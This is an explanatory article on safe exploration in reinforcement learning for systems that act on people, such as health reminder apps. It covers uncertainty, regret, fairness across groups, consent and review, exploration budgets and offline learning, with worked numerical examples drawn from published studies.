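# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when the model of the people is uncertain

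## The problem of learning by trial on people

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the result. It has to experiment because nobody supplies the right answers in advance. A bad trial in a video game harms nobody, but engineers also use the method in systems that deal with people. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list prompts to exercise, nudges to attend a court hearing and personalised explanations of mathematics. Every trial in these systems affects somebody, who may get a useless message or a confusing lesson so that the system can find out what works. Safe exploration is the study of how to keep such trials few and mild while still learning from them.

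### The parts of a learning system

Take an imaginary app for people recovering from a knee injury. Twice a day, morning and evening, the app decides whether to send a reminder to do ten minutes of exercises. Each person stays for 70 days, which makes 140 decisions. (The dimensions are those of Oralytics, a toothbrushing app that Trella and colleagues designed.)

At each decision the app reads the *state*, which is whatever it records about the situation, such as whether it is morning or evening, whether it is a weekday or weekend, and whether the person exercised yesterday. It takes an *action*, here sending or not sending, and then receives a *reward*, for example 1 if the phone's motion sensor registers the exercises and 0 if not. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance, such as sending on 60% of weekday evenings. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*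 (2026) gives the cycle that most methods share: observe the state, apply an action, observe the new state and the reward. The system uses the growing record of these observations to revise the policy.

The *environment* is everything outside the system that the system interacts with, such as a table and some blocks for a robot arm, or the person for the reminder app. The standard notation p(s′ | s, a) means the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the app, it could be the probability that a person who skipped yesterday's exercises and has now received a reminder will do them tonight and start tomorrow from a better position. A *human model* estimates these probabilities to predict how a person responds to each action in each situation. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a reanalysis of a trial of the walking app HeartSteps, treats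 each of 27 users as a separate environment.

The *horizon* is how far ahead the system counts rewards. It is usually set by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward i steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power i − 1, so with γ = 0 only the next reward matters. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) point out in *Personalized HeartSteps* that a suggestion tends to raise activity at once but lower it later, through habituation or burden, so a system with a very short horizon may send too many. But a long horizon requires estimates of delayed effects, which are poor when there is little data. Trella and colleagues therefore chose a *contextual bandit*, a method that learns the best action for each state and ignores how the action affects later states. Liao and colleagues compromised with an app that keeps a "dosage" score, which shrinks by 5% at each decision and rises by one after a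 recent suggestion. At five decisions a day, a suggestion keeps half its weight for nearly three days. The app uses the score to estimate how much one more suggestion would reduce later activity, and it sends the suggestion with the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds that loss, within fixed limits.

The system must also choose between exploring and exploiting. Suppose that after ten days a person has exercised on six of ten occasions with a reminder and five of ten without. Exploiting means sending the reminder, since that looks better so far. *Exploration* means taking an action partly to learn its effect when another action currently looks better. Here it means sometimes withholding the reminder, because a difference of one session in ten is weak evidence that reminders help. Liao and colleagues describe a weight-loss study that separated the two completely. Of 24 decisions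 over twelve weeks, the system made 10 at random among three kinds of intervention, trying each about three times, and used the other 14 to apply whatever had worked best.

*Regret* is the total shortfall in outcomes during exploration compared with always using the best policy. If a reminder raises the chance of exercising from 50% to 60%, always sending one yields 84 sessions over the 140 decisions. Tossing a coin each time to decide whether to send one yields 77, a regret of seven sessions. If the *baseline policy*, what people would receive without the learning system, is one fixed reminder every morning, it also yields 77. The coin-tossing app then has a regret of seven sessions but no shortfall relative to the baseline, so the two quantities need separate names.

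### Three kinds of uncertainty about people

An app can be wrong about a person for different reasons, which need different remedies. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes uncertainty due to chance in the environment (*aleatoric*), limited training data (*epistemic*) and the inadequacy of the model itself.

Chance variation is the spread in one person's responses to the same action in the same state. An app that had the 60% figure exactly right still could not predict the person's response tonight. Ignorance is uncertainty about the 60% figure itself, and more data reduce it, though slowly. If the app sends a reminder at half of the 140 decisions and the decisions are independent, the estimated effect of a reminder has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, against a true effect of 10. After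 70 days, reminders would appear harmful in the records of roughly one person in nine. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 392 decisions, almost three full stays.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the theory guarantees a model's ignorance will disappear only with unlimited data, and even then only if the data sufficiently cover the possible cases and the model is flexible enough to approximate the truth. When the model is of people, the last two conditions often fail.

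*Coverage* is how well a data set includes the situations and actions that a given policy would produce. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a minimal example of poor coverage. A hidden coin determines the answer to any question asked at place B but has no influence on anything at place A. A million observations at A don't reduce the uncertainty about B, while a single observation at B removes it. The data behind Oralytics had nearly the same gap. They came from an earlier study that followed 32 people through 56 brushing windows each, 1,792 in all, and sent no messages. Another thousand such windows would have shown more about how people brush unprompted, but would have provided no direct evidence of how they respond to a message. Engineers often train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance. This check can miss the gap,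 because Young proves that under some kinds of training the disagreement falls to zero while the ignorance remains.

*Misspecification* means that no model in the class being fitted describes the real people correctly. More data then lead only to the best of the wrong models. Talvitie and colleagues built a small simulated world to show the harm this can do. An agent walks down a hallway, with a penalty for each step, to reach a prize that it wins only if a cycling light is at full strength when it arrives. Nothing in this world is random, but predicting the light requires its last two readings, and the agent's model uses only the current one. The researchers gave the agent the best-fitting model of that kind, so extra data could not have improved it. The model treated the pattern as noise and gave each of two prize lights a one-in-three chance of coming on, so the predicted chance of the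 prize, which needs both, was one in nine. Agents that planned with this model did not learn a good policy, while an agent without any model did. With ten prize lights instead of two, the predicted chance fell to 1 in 59,049, although the task was the same. The model's predictions also varied less, which is usually taken as a sign of greater certainty.

The equivalent error with people is easy to make. Liao and colleagues report that in the first HeartSteps trial, the effect of a suggestion declined the longer a person had been in the study. A model that assumes a constant effect will converge on an average that is too low for the early weeks and too high for the late ones. A larger trial of the same length will make that average more precise without correcting the error.

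The borders between the three kinds can shift. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring more can reduce apparent chance. A response that looks random may turn out to be regular once the app records that the person works night shifts. Researchers also disagree over labels. *Position* (2025), on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that counts the error from a limited model class as irreducible chance and another that does not, because a better class would remove it. For anyone running the app, how to fix an error matters more than what to call it, and collecting more of the same records fixes only some of these errors.

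### How people differ from robots

Much of the research on safe exploration concerns robots. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (2023) that a robot learning without a model cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Learning on people adds further difficulties.

Observations are scarce. Three yes-or-no features give the reminder app eight states, or sixteen combinations with two actions. 140 decisions therefore provide an average of fewer than nine observations per combination, and fewer still at weekends. Some real systems provide even less data. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, describe LowSalt4Life 2, which may notify people with high blood pressure when they arrive at a grocery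 store or restaurant. The researchers expected two to four decisions per person per week and scheduled the first update after two months, when each participant would have supplied perhaps 17 to 35 observations.

People differ from one another much more than robots of the same make do, which complicates the natural answer of pooling data across people. In *HabitWalk*, Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the strength of a walking habit in 24 people over 105 days and found that its course varied strongly from person to person. When Trella and colleagues fitted one model to all 32 earlier toothbrush users, the simulated brushing varied too little, both between people and within each person.

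People also adapt, and they can leave. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity* covers 93 students who used an activity app for six weeks. Sending a message rather than none added 729 steps a day at first, but the effect then shrank. *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (2020) warns that a poor policy can lower engagement and may make people more likely to abandon treatment. Such departures would also bias the data, because the people the policy served worst would stop contributing to it and the policy would look better than it was.

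Talvitie and colleagues restarted their hallway every 500 steps and ran each experiment 50 times from the beginning, but a person can't be reset. Someone who received fourteen pointless reminders in the first week still has that history in the second. The app also can't try both actions on the same person at the same moment, so it has to compare different moments or different people, and the differences between them get mixed up with the effect of the reminder.

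The hardest problem, and I think the one most likely to go unnoticed, is harm that no sensor records. Gu and colleagues observe that a collision or a broken robot arm can supply a training signal automatically, but compatibility with human values cannot. Sensors can detect some hazards to app users. HeartSteps, for example, sends nothing when the phone's readings suggest that the person may be driving. But sensors don't record irritation, guilt or a spoiled dinner, and often they don't record the benefit either. The LowSalt4Life 2 team could not sense whether people chose low-salt food, so it rewarded the algorithm when they opened the app within 30 minutes. Gonzalez and colleagues concede that this proxy may fail late in the study, when a person who has formed the habit no longer needs to open the app and the algorithm may reduce reminders that were still helping.

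### Three sources of knowledge

A designer can learn about people's responses from past records, from simulated people, or from the people the system is serving.

*Offline data* are records of past interactions with real people, collected under an earlier policy. Learning from them exposes nobody to a new trial. Their main weakness is limited coverage, and how limited it is depends on what the earlier policy did. The first HeartSteps trial followed 37 adults for 42 days with five decisions a day, and the app sent a suggestion at random with probability 0.30. That gives up to 7,770 decision points with both actions well represented. The Oralytics records, by contrast, lack most of what one would want from them.

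A *simulator* is a human model that stands in for people so that designers can train a policy without them. Designers can reset it, run it thousands of times and try reckless policies on it without hurting anyone, but it isn't guaranteed to be right. The *simulator gap*, the difference between how simulated and real people respond to the same action, reflects all the ignorance and misspecification in the underlying model. Trella and colleagues had no data on messages, so they asked experts for a plausible range of effects and built several variants of their simulator. They used these to compare candidate algorithms, which requires less accuracy from the simulator than training the policy itself.

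*Online learning* updates the policy from the responses of the people it is acting on. It is the only one of the three that yields evidence about how these people respond to this policy, so only it can expose errors in the other two. It is also slow, and its mistakes harm the people it learns from.

Designers usually take them in that order. They build a human model from past records, then use it as a simulator to train or compare policies. Online learning then begins from the resulting policy, prior or model, which is called a *warm start*. In a *cold start*, the system would begin with no knowledge, and the first participants would be exposed to the resulting mistakes. In HeartSteps, for example, data from the first trial supplied both the algorithm's prior and the simulator for testing it, and the second version then updated nightly on its own participants. *reBandit* (2024) describes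 a similar plan for an app to reduce cannabis use. New records can go back into the model for another round, as in the DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) loop, which repeatedly runs the current policy, adds the new data to the old and refits. A warm start can carry old errors forward. The first HeartSteps trial enrolled healthy, sedentary adults and the second enrolled people with stage 1 hypertension, so the algorithm's prior came from a somewhat different group of people.

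## Counting the costs and deciding who may bear them

### Four kinds of cost

Designers can list the costs of a trial before the system learns anything. In the knee app, the most obvious is the lost benefit when the app withholds a reminder from someone who would have exercised with it. Each reminder also interrupts the person, who has to read and dismiss it. Too many reminders can lead the person to mute or delete the app and lose whatever it would have offered later. The app could also do lasting harm, for example by urging extra exercises on someone with a swollen knee who then tears a ligament.

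Which of these matters most depends on the system. In *Effective Warm Start for the Online Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning based mHealth Intervention* (2017), Zhu and Liao worry that users will disengage, because health apps often make their first few decisions at random to gather data. With drugs, lasting harm is the greater worry. Baek and Farias point out in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) that the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin varies up to tenfold between patients, and that a wrong dose can have severe adverse effects.

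A designer can combine forgone benefit, burden and disengagement into one regret total by giving them a common unit. Suppose a completed session counts as 1 and an unwanted reminder as −0.05. Twenty unwanted reminders then add as much regret as one missed session. If someone deletes the app with 50 days and 100 decisions left, and reminders would have raised their completion rate from 50% to 60%, that adds 10 to the total. People can argue about the weights, but the total does rise as any of the three increases.

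Regret undercounts a torn ligament because the total ends with the person's 70 days, while the injury may last for years. The usual definition for a contextual bandit, used in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017), compares each chosen action with the best action for the situation at that moment. It therefore misses damage even within the 70 days. If the injury happens on day 10, the best action for the next 60 days is to leave the person alone. An app that does so adds nothing more to its regret, so its total for this person stays at about one session. Even with a large penalty for injuries, the algorithm could accept one in return for enough extra sessions elsewhere. It is safer to forbid actions that could cause injury, as HeartSteps does when it sends nothing to someone who may be driving.

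A regret total also doesn't show how the losses were divided. A regret of seven sessions could mean that seven people missed one session each or that one person missed seven. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) instead uses the geometric mean of the rewards, which is lower when the same total is divided unequally. The paper also corrects an earlier version of this measure, which averaged each round's reward over all the ways the experiment might have gone, then took the geometric mean of those averages. Suppose each round serves one person, and a coin toss decides which of two people gets a 90% chance of success and which gets 10%. Before the toss, each can expect 50%, so the earlier measure gives 50%. After the toss, the geometric mean is 30%, whichever way the coin lands.

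### What a trial costs and what it can save

Suppose that current practice succeeds for 60% of people and that an untried action would succeed for either 50% or 70%. To find out which, designers give the action to one group and current practice to another of the same size. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 384 people per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

The first bracket sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real ten-point difference. The second bracket is the chance variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference.

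If the action is worse, the 384 people who receive it have about 192 successes instead of 230, a loss of 38. If the action is better and the designers wrongly discard it, the next 10,000 people have 6,000 successes instead of 7,000. With a trial of this size, the designers would make that mistake about one time in six. On average, then, testing a better action gains 38 successes during the trial and about 830 afterwards. Based on successes alone, the trial is worth running if the action has more than about a 4% chance of being better.

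That conclusion depends on how many people remain after the trial. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) treats choosing a trial's size as a way of allocating welfare within a finite population, because a larger trial makes a wrong choice less likely but leaves fewer people to benefit from a right one. A clinic with 1,000 patients would have only 232 left after this trial, and the action would then need about a 40% chance of being better. A smaller trial isn't necessarily better for patients. With 100 people per group, a worse action loses 10 successes instead of 38, but the trial would miss a better action about two times in three. *Beyond ATE* (2025) raises the same concern about adaptive experiments: an algorithm that strongly limits losses during the experiment may collect too little data to choose well for everyone afterwards.

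A reliable simulator could replace the trial. It would save the 38 successes if the action was worse. If the action was better, the simulator would let the comparison group have it too and remove the one-in-six risk of missing it. A misleading simulator can lose far more successes than a trial. If it shows 70% for an action that achieves 50%, and the designers release the action without a trial, the next 10,000 people lose 1,000 successes unless somebody notices. If it shows 50% for an action that would achieve 70%, the loss is again 1,000, and nobody is likely to notice because no real person receives the action.

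Designers might use the simulator only to choose which actions to try. This is less risky, but rejecting a worse action saves 38 successes, while rejecting a better one loses about 870. The simulator would have to reject about 23 worse actions for every better one before screening saved more successes than it lost. Screening is more valuable if the worse action can cause lasting harm. If that action injured one person in a hundred, each correct rejection would also prevent about four injuries.

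Zhu and Liao tested a warm start on simulated people. They began learning from the data and decision rule of an earlier study of 40 people, also simulated, and the resulting policies averaged 1,405 steps a day, against 1,335 for the better of two random starts. The conditions were very favourable because the same equations, with almost identical settings, generated both groups, so the earlier data could hardly have been misleading.

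### Who pays for the learning

In this example, 384 people bear the risk and 10,000 later people stand to gain. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current user, who would prefer the action that looks best now. Early participants can get less than later ones even when the trials are harmless. *Active Inference with People* (2026) reports an adaptive ability test with 200 online participants and notes that the late ones probably received more accurate results than the early ones.

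A small group can lose because the system learns too little about it. If 5% of people belong to a minority, a trial of 768 includes about 38 of them, or 19 per action. The standard error of the difference is then 16 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a ten-point loss for this group. Matching the precision of the full trial would require 768 minority members, but the population of 10,768 contains only 538. *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (2026) proposes an algorithm that enforces fairness constraints when it allocates treatments across subgroups. The paper also calculates how many more observations these constraints require. Its evidence so far comes from synthetic data, and it leaves participants' welfare and preferences to future work.

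A group can also lose because it does most of the exploring. In a simple case from Baek and Farias, groups A and B can both receive treatment 1, and each also has a better treatment of its own. Somebody has to try treatment 1 often enough to establish that it is worse. If a member of A loses 0.5 with each try and a member of B loses 0.7, the plan with the smallest total loss is to experiment only on A, and B gets the knowledge without experimenting. In a simulation of 3,000 steps, a standard algorithm followed this plan almost exactly, and group B practically stopped exploring after about 200 steps. Baek and Farias prove that under broad conditions any policy that minimises total regret will behave this way.

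They then calculated what would happen with warfarin dosing, using records of 5,700 patients, three dose levels and three racial groups. They compared each group learning alone, the policy with the lowest total regret, and a "Nash" policy that maximises the product of the groups' gains from sharing data. A group that gains almost nothing pulls that product towards zero. The regret figures below are on a logarithmic scale for a very long run of patients.

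| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, sharing data removes almost all of group B's regret but less than a tenth of group C's. The fairer Nash policy more than triples C's gain and reduces the total gain by only 0.8%. The reduction was much larger in artificial cases where a single group had access to every action, with a median of 33% for three groups and 52% for fifty.

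Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, aim to minimise the regret of the worst-off group. Their algorithm keeps a list of the actions that might still be best for some group. At each step it spreads the exploration of these actions as widely as it can while capping each group's expected loss, so a group that would lose a lot explores less. If all groups can take all actions, the worst-case regret is divided by the square root of the number of groups, so with four groups it is half what it would be with one. Sharing data doesn't help if the groups have no actions in common.

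More data can even hurt a minority. Raghavan and colleagues imagine a navigation service that is learning about two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can take only the top bridge. Most of the minority can take only the bottom one, but one in twenty can take either. The algorithm favours options it has less data on. The majority supplies plenty of data on the top bridge, so the algorithm sends the minority users who have a choice over the bottom one. If the top bridge is faster, these users would have done better without the majority's data. If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's data help them. No algorithm can guarantee the better result in both cases.

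The losses in this example are tiny because it assumes that the gap between the bridges shrinks as the number of users grows. With a million users, the gap is a tenth of a percentage point, and the roughly 2,500 people who have a choice lose at most 2.5 successes in total. Baek and Farias call the example somewhat pathological and show that the harm disappears if learning continues indefinitely. Real studies end, though, so the harm is still possible.

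Giving every group the same number of trials may not equalise the burden. *Signed Exposure* (2026) examines systems that direct potentially harmful attention at people. When its policy gave two groups equal exposure, one group's burden settled at 1.47 times the other's. The algorithm could learn to equalise the burdens with negligible downside, so the main decision was which quantity to equalise. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds a similar problem in recommender systems, where the same pressure to try new things burdens some users more than others.

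Protecting every individual is harder still. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) uses averages that give extra weight to the worst rounds, and proves that learning slows sharply as that weight increases. With eight actions and an exponent of −3 (an ordinary average has an exponent of 1), the lower bound on regret is eight times the usual one, ignoring constants. Reaching the same regret would take 64 times as many rounds. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) points out that if only the single worst round counts, regret cannot shrink to zero, because somebody has to be the first to receive each bad action.

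### Consent, equipoise and review

Medicine has long had rules about imposing such burdens on people. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* traces them to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi medical experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) applies the Belmont principles to systems that experiment autonomously. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means minimising their risk, and justice means distributing the risk fairly. Medical research applies these principles by requiring consent, equipoise and independent review.

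Consent requires that people know what they are agreeing to. Nobody can predict what a learning system will do to a given person on day 40, but a consent form can list every action the system may take, how often it may take each one, and how to withdraw.

Equipoise is uncertainty about which treatment is better. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) gives two conditions: experts must be uncertain about the treatment's effectiveness, and the trial's design must be able to resolve that uncertainty. The untried action in the example meets the first condition if its success rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, because its expected success rate is then 60%, the same as current practice. A trial with 100 people per group arguably fails the second condition, since it would usually fail to detect that an action is better.

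Exploration can conflict with equipoise because it gives people an action that currently looks worse. After ten people, the evidence that it is worse is weak and experts can still reasonably disagree, but after several hundred the evidence may settle the question. A system that explores at a constant rate forever will therefore eventually explore without equipoise, unless people's responses may have changed in the meantime.

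In an independent review, a board with no stake in the project weighs the risks beforehand. Boards usually approve a fixed protocol, but a learning system revises its policy while it runs, so the board can instead approve which actions the system may take, the limits on them and the conditions for stopping.

These requirements apply to few product experiments. In the United States, the main federal rule on consent and ethics boards covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it usually doesn't cover a private company testing its own product. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of a book on online experiments, reports that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year, sometimes on millions of users. Bird and colleagues were concerned that autonomous experimentation was spreading to transportation and healthcare,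 which large populations depend on.

The hard case is the emotional-contagion study that Facebook published with academic co-authors in 2014. For one week in January 2012, the company ran an experiment on 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer of their friends' positive posts and others fewer of the negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The researchers relied on Facebook's general data-use policy for consent. Cornell University's review board decided it did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. The journal later published an expression of concern.

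The study does reasonably well on equipoise, since people disagreed about whether friends' good news lifts or lowers their mood. It does badly on independent review, and also on consent, because users had only a general policy, which didn't mention that the company might try to change their mood. The average effect was very small, but a count of words could not show whether a few vulnerable people had a much worse week.

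Defenders of such experiments reply that not running them also harms people. Facebook was already choosing everyone's posts with an algorithm whose emotional effects were largely unknown, and would have gone on doing so without an experiment. The trial example supports this reply, since refusing to test a better action leaves later people with 1,000 fewer successes. Current practice may also never have been tested. But the argument supports running an experiment, not hiding it from the people in it. Facebook could have asked for volunteers and accepted a smaller and less typical sample. The argument also holds only if a success is good for the person concerned. If the system's reward is time spent in the app, 1,000 extra successes may benefit only the company.

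### Learning without deliberate exploration

Sometimes a system can learn without exploring deliberately. A *greedy* algorithm always takes the action that currently looks best for the person it is serving, but bad luck at the start can make it settle on the wrong one. Suppose reminders do help, but the first ten lead to only three sessions, while ten occasions without a reminder lead to five. A greedy app then stops sending reminders and never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

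Differences between people can prevent this. Suppose the app estimates how a reminder's effect depends on tiredness and the day of the week, and sends reminders only to people they seem to help. If people vary enough, the app keeps making both choices and improving both estimates. Bastani and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm can then reduce regret about as fast as any exploring algorithm in the long run. Their guarantee requires only two actions, people who arrive independently from an unchanging population, and rewards that follow a linear model or a close relative of one. It also requires *covariate diversity*, which means that whatever the current estimates are, the people who would receive each action still differ from one another in every feature of the model and every combination of features.

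Raghavan and colleagues observe that the assumptions imply that each action is the best one for a constant fraction of people. The guarantee therefore does not cover an action that is worse for everyone or better for everyone, and the untried action in the trial example could well be either. With more than two actions, or without enough diversity, Bastani and colleagues can show only that the greedy algorithm succeeds with some probability.

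Raghavan and colleagues prove a related result for any number of actions, assuming that one set of weights governs all of them. If small random variations affect every feature, a greedy algorithm that updates in batches nearly matches the best possible algorithm, and the harm that a majority can do to a minority almost disappears. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies a setting without such variation, in which self-interested people each make a few decisions and pass on what they learned. For every problem of this kind, there is some chance that they settle permanently on an inferior option.

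In practice, greedy learning often works. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison in which it had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public data sets. Since nobody can be sure in advance that the conditions hold, they propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that starts greedy and uses the incoming data to test whether its estimates are converging as fast as they should. If they aren't, it switches to ordinary exploration. At that point, the people in charge can also decide whether to test the neglected action or drop it.

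### The exploration budget

Before the first trial, the team should write down how much exploration it will allow and who will bear it. For the trial of 768 people, the document might look like this.

| What the budget states | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Baseline and outcome | Current practice, with 60% success; how and when the team measures success |
| Actions | The untried action; nothing with a credible risk of lasting harm, whatever its expected benefit |
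| Need for exploration | Why past records, simulation or greedy learning cannot answer the question |
| Size | 384 people per action, for 80% power to detect a ten-point difference; what happens if the result is unclear |
| Limit on total loss | An expected loss of 38 successes if the true rate is 50%; a pause if the action falls 66 successes behind |
| Limit per person | The most messages anyone may receive in a day; a way to leave without losing other care |
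| Shares by group | Number of people, expected loss and expected precision for each group, including small ones |
| Who gains | The next 10,000 people; the 768 participants get first access if the action proves better |
| Use of a simulator | Which actions it ruled out, and which of those the team will still test on a few people |
| Authority | What participants agreed to, who reviewed the plan, and who outside the team can stop it |

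The pause at a shortfall of 66 successes allows for bad luck. If the action really succeeded 50% of the time, the final shortfall would typically be within 14 successes of 38, and the shortfall would reach 66 in only about 3% of trials. A shortfall that large therefore suggests that the action is worse than anyone assumed when they approved the trial. The document sets these limits, and a rule inside the learning algorithm has to enforce them at every decision.

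## Getting what past records can give

Anyone setting the exploration budget has to explain why past records cannot answer the question, because sometimes they can. Offline data can supply a first policy and an estimate of how well it would do, without new trials. How far to trust either depends on which actions the old policy took, how often, and why.

### Copying and recombining

The simplest use of records is imitation, or *behaviour cloning*. The designer trains a model to predict what the earlier decision-maker did in each state, and the new policy takes the predicted action. This method exposes people to little that is new, but it also repeats the earlier mistakes. Copying only the most successful episodes helps somewhat, although some of them succeeded by luck.

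*Offline reinforcement learning* estimates what each action leads to. It fits a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, so that each record roughly satisfies

Q(s, a) = reward + γ × (the best Q in the next state)

Value therefore passes backwards from later states to earlier ones, so the method can join the start of one person's history to the end of another's. In the knee app, some people may exercise in the morning after an evening reminder, and others who exercised in the morning may keep exercising all week. The method then gives the evening reminder a high value, even though no one's record contains the whole sequence.

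Choosing the action with the best estimated value is unreliable when the records contain few examples of it. If the old policy sent only two reminders in some state and both led to a session, the estimated success rate is 100%, but both would succeed 36% of the time even if the true rate were 60%. Where the records contain no reminders, a neural network still produces an estimate, and nothing in the data corrects it. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick the action whose value is most overestimated. *Bellman backups*, which update the value of each state using the estimated values of later states, then spread the error to earlier states. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes two common remedies, which are to keep the policy close to actions that the data support or to lower the value estimates of the others.

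*Conservative Q-learning* lowers the estimates. While fitting Q, it adds a penalty:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The first term sums over all the actions and depends mostly on the highest estimates, so reducing the penalty lowers those estimates. The second term raises the estimates for recorded actions. The two effects roughly cancel for actions that are common in the records, but the downward effect is stronger for rare ones.

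A one-step example shows how strong the penalty can be. Suppose 60% of reminders lead to a session, as do 50% of occasions without one, and α is 0.1. If the old policy sent reminders half the time, the estimates hardly change. If it sent them 10% of the time, the estimated value of a reminder falls from 0.60 to 0.41 and that of sending nothing rises from 0.50 to 0.52, so the new policy never sends a reminder. More records in the same proportions don't change this, because the penalty depends on an action's share of the records, not its count. The designer therefore has to reduce α as the data grow.

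Companies already use these methods for phone notifications. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) chose offline learning because a bad exploratory policy can harm users. The system's designers still added some well-controlled exploration when they collected the data, because a log of one unvarying policy gives the learner little to recombine.

### Steering people without examples of steering

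Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested recombination on real people in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put three ingredients in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. They wanted an agent that would lead its partner to play better.

For the first experiment, the researchers recorded pairs of people in 20 games of 1,200 steps under the normal rules. In five more games, one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other didn't know about the reward. The researchers then changed the scoring. In one kitchen a soup counted double if the human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. They rescored the old games under the new rules and trained agents on the rescored games with conservative Q-learning.

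Ten people played with the agents, in 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. The offline agents scored higher on average than two imitators, one trained on all the records and one on the ten best games. They also beat an agent that had practised in a simulator with other artificial players. In one game, the offline agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. The researchers checked the records and found that nobody had done this. The records contained only parts of the sequence, such as players picking up a plate by mistake and leaving it on a counter.

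In the second experiment, the agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from the previous four states. The records were 20 games in each of two kitchens where players could block each other. This time one player knew that tomato soups counted double and the other knew only that some information was missing, so the records did include attempts at influence. The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions until the partner turned to the tomatoes, and it outscored the agents that did not estimate a strategy. When the researchers paired all the agents with a scripted partner that always took onions, the agents scored about the same. The advantage with real people must therefore have come largely from changing what those people did.

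That control is the best part of the evidence. The researchers also report much higher scores in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but some of that rise would occur anyway because a game starts with no soup cooking. Ten players is a small sample. The five games with a secret task were designed to widen the coverage, and an ordinary company log may lack such variety. The only objective was the game's score. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent that influences people towards the wrong objective can make them do worse.

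### Giving the next study a head start

Zhu and Liao's warm start, tested on simulated walkers, uses the decision rule from the earlier study as the first policy for each new user. Every later update includes the 1,680 earlier decisions but gives them the combined weight of one new observation, so after nine decisions for a new user they make up a tenth of the evidence. The app can start updating the policy after one decision, whereas the two comparison methods first made 5 or 10 decisions at random.

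The benefit depended on how far ahead the algorithm counted rewards. With 50 decisions per user, the advantage over the comparison method with 10 random decisions was 29 steps a day at a discount factor of 0, 168 at 0.8 and 52 at 0.95. Old data probably help more with delayed effects because those take more data to estimate, though the advantage didn't rise steadily with the discount factor. Giving the old data little weight limits the damage if the earlier people were different from the new user, but the new user's first policy still comes entirely from that data.

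A policy trained on records may also fail to improve on the system people already use. In *Bootstrapping Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2023) built an interface that turns a user's eye movements into navigation commands. They first trained it on records of a default interface. They acknowledge that this training alone may not beat the default, so they then refined the interface while people used it. With 12 participants, the refined version reached the goal more often than the default.

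### Estimating a policy's value from old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates what a new policy would achieve, using records that a different policy produced. The basic method, *importance sampling*, multiplies the outcome of each recorded sequence by a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded action ÷ old policy's probability of it)

If the knee app used to send reminders at random 10% of the time, evaluating a policy of always sending one gives each recorded reminder a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 and every other record a weight of 0. Among 1,000 single decisions, about 100 match the policy. If 60 of those led to a session, the estimate is 10 × 60 ÷ 1,000, or 60%, with a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Here that means averaging over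 the 100 matches, which reduces the standard error to 4.9 points.

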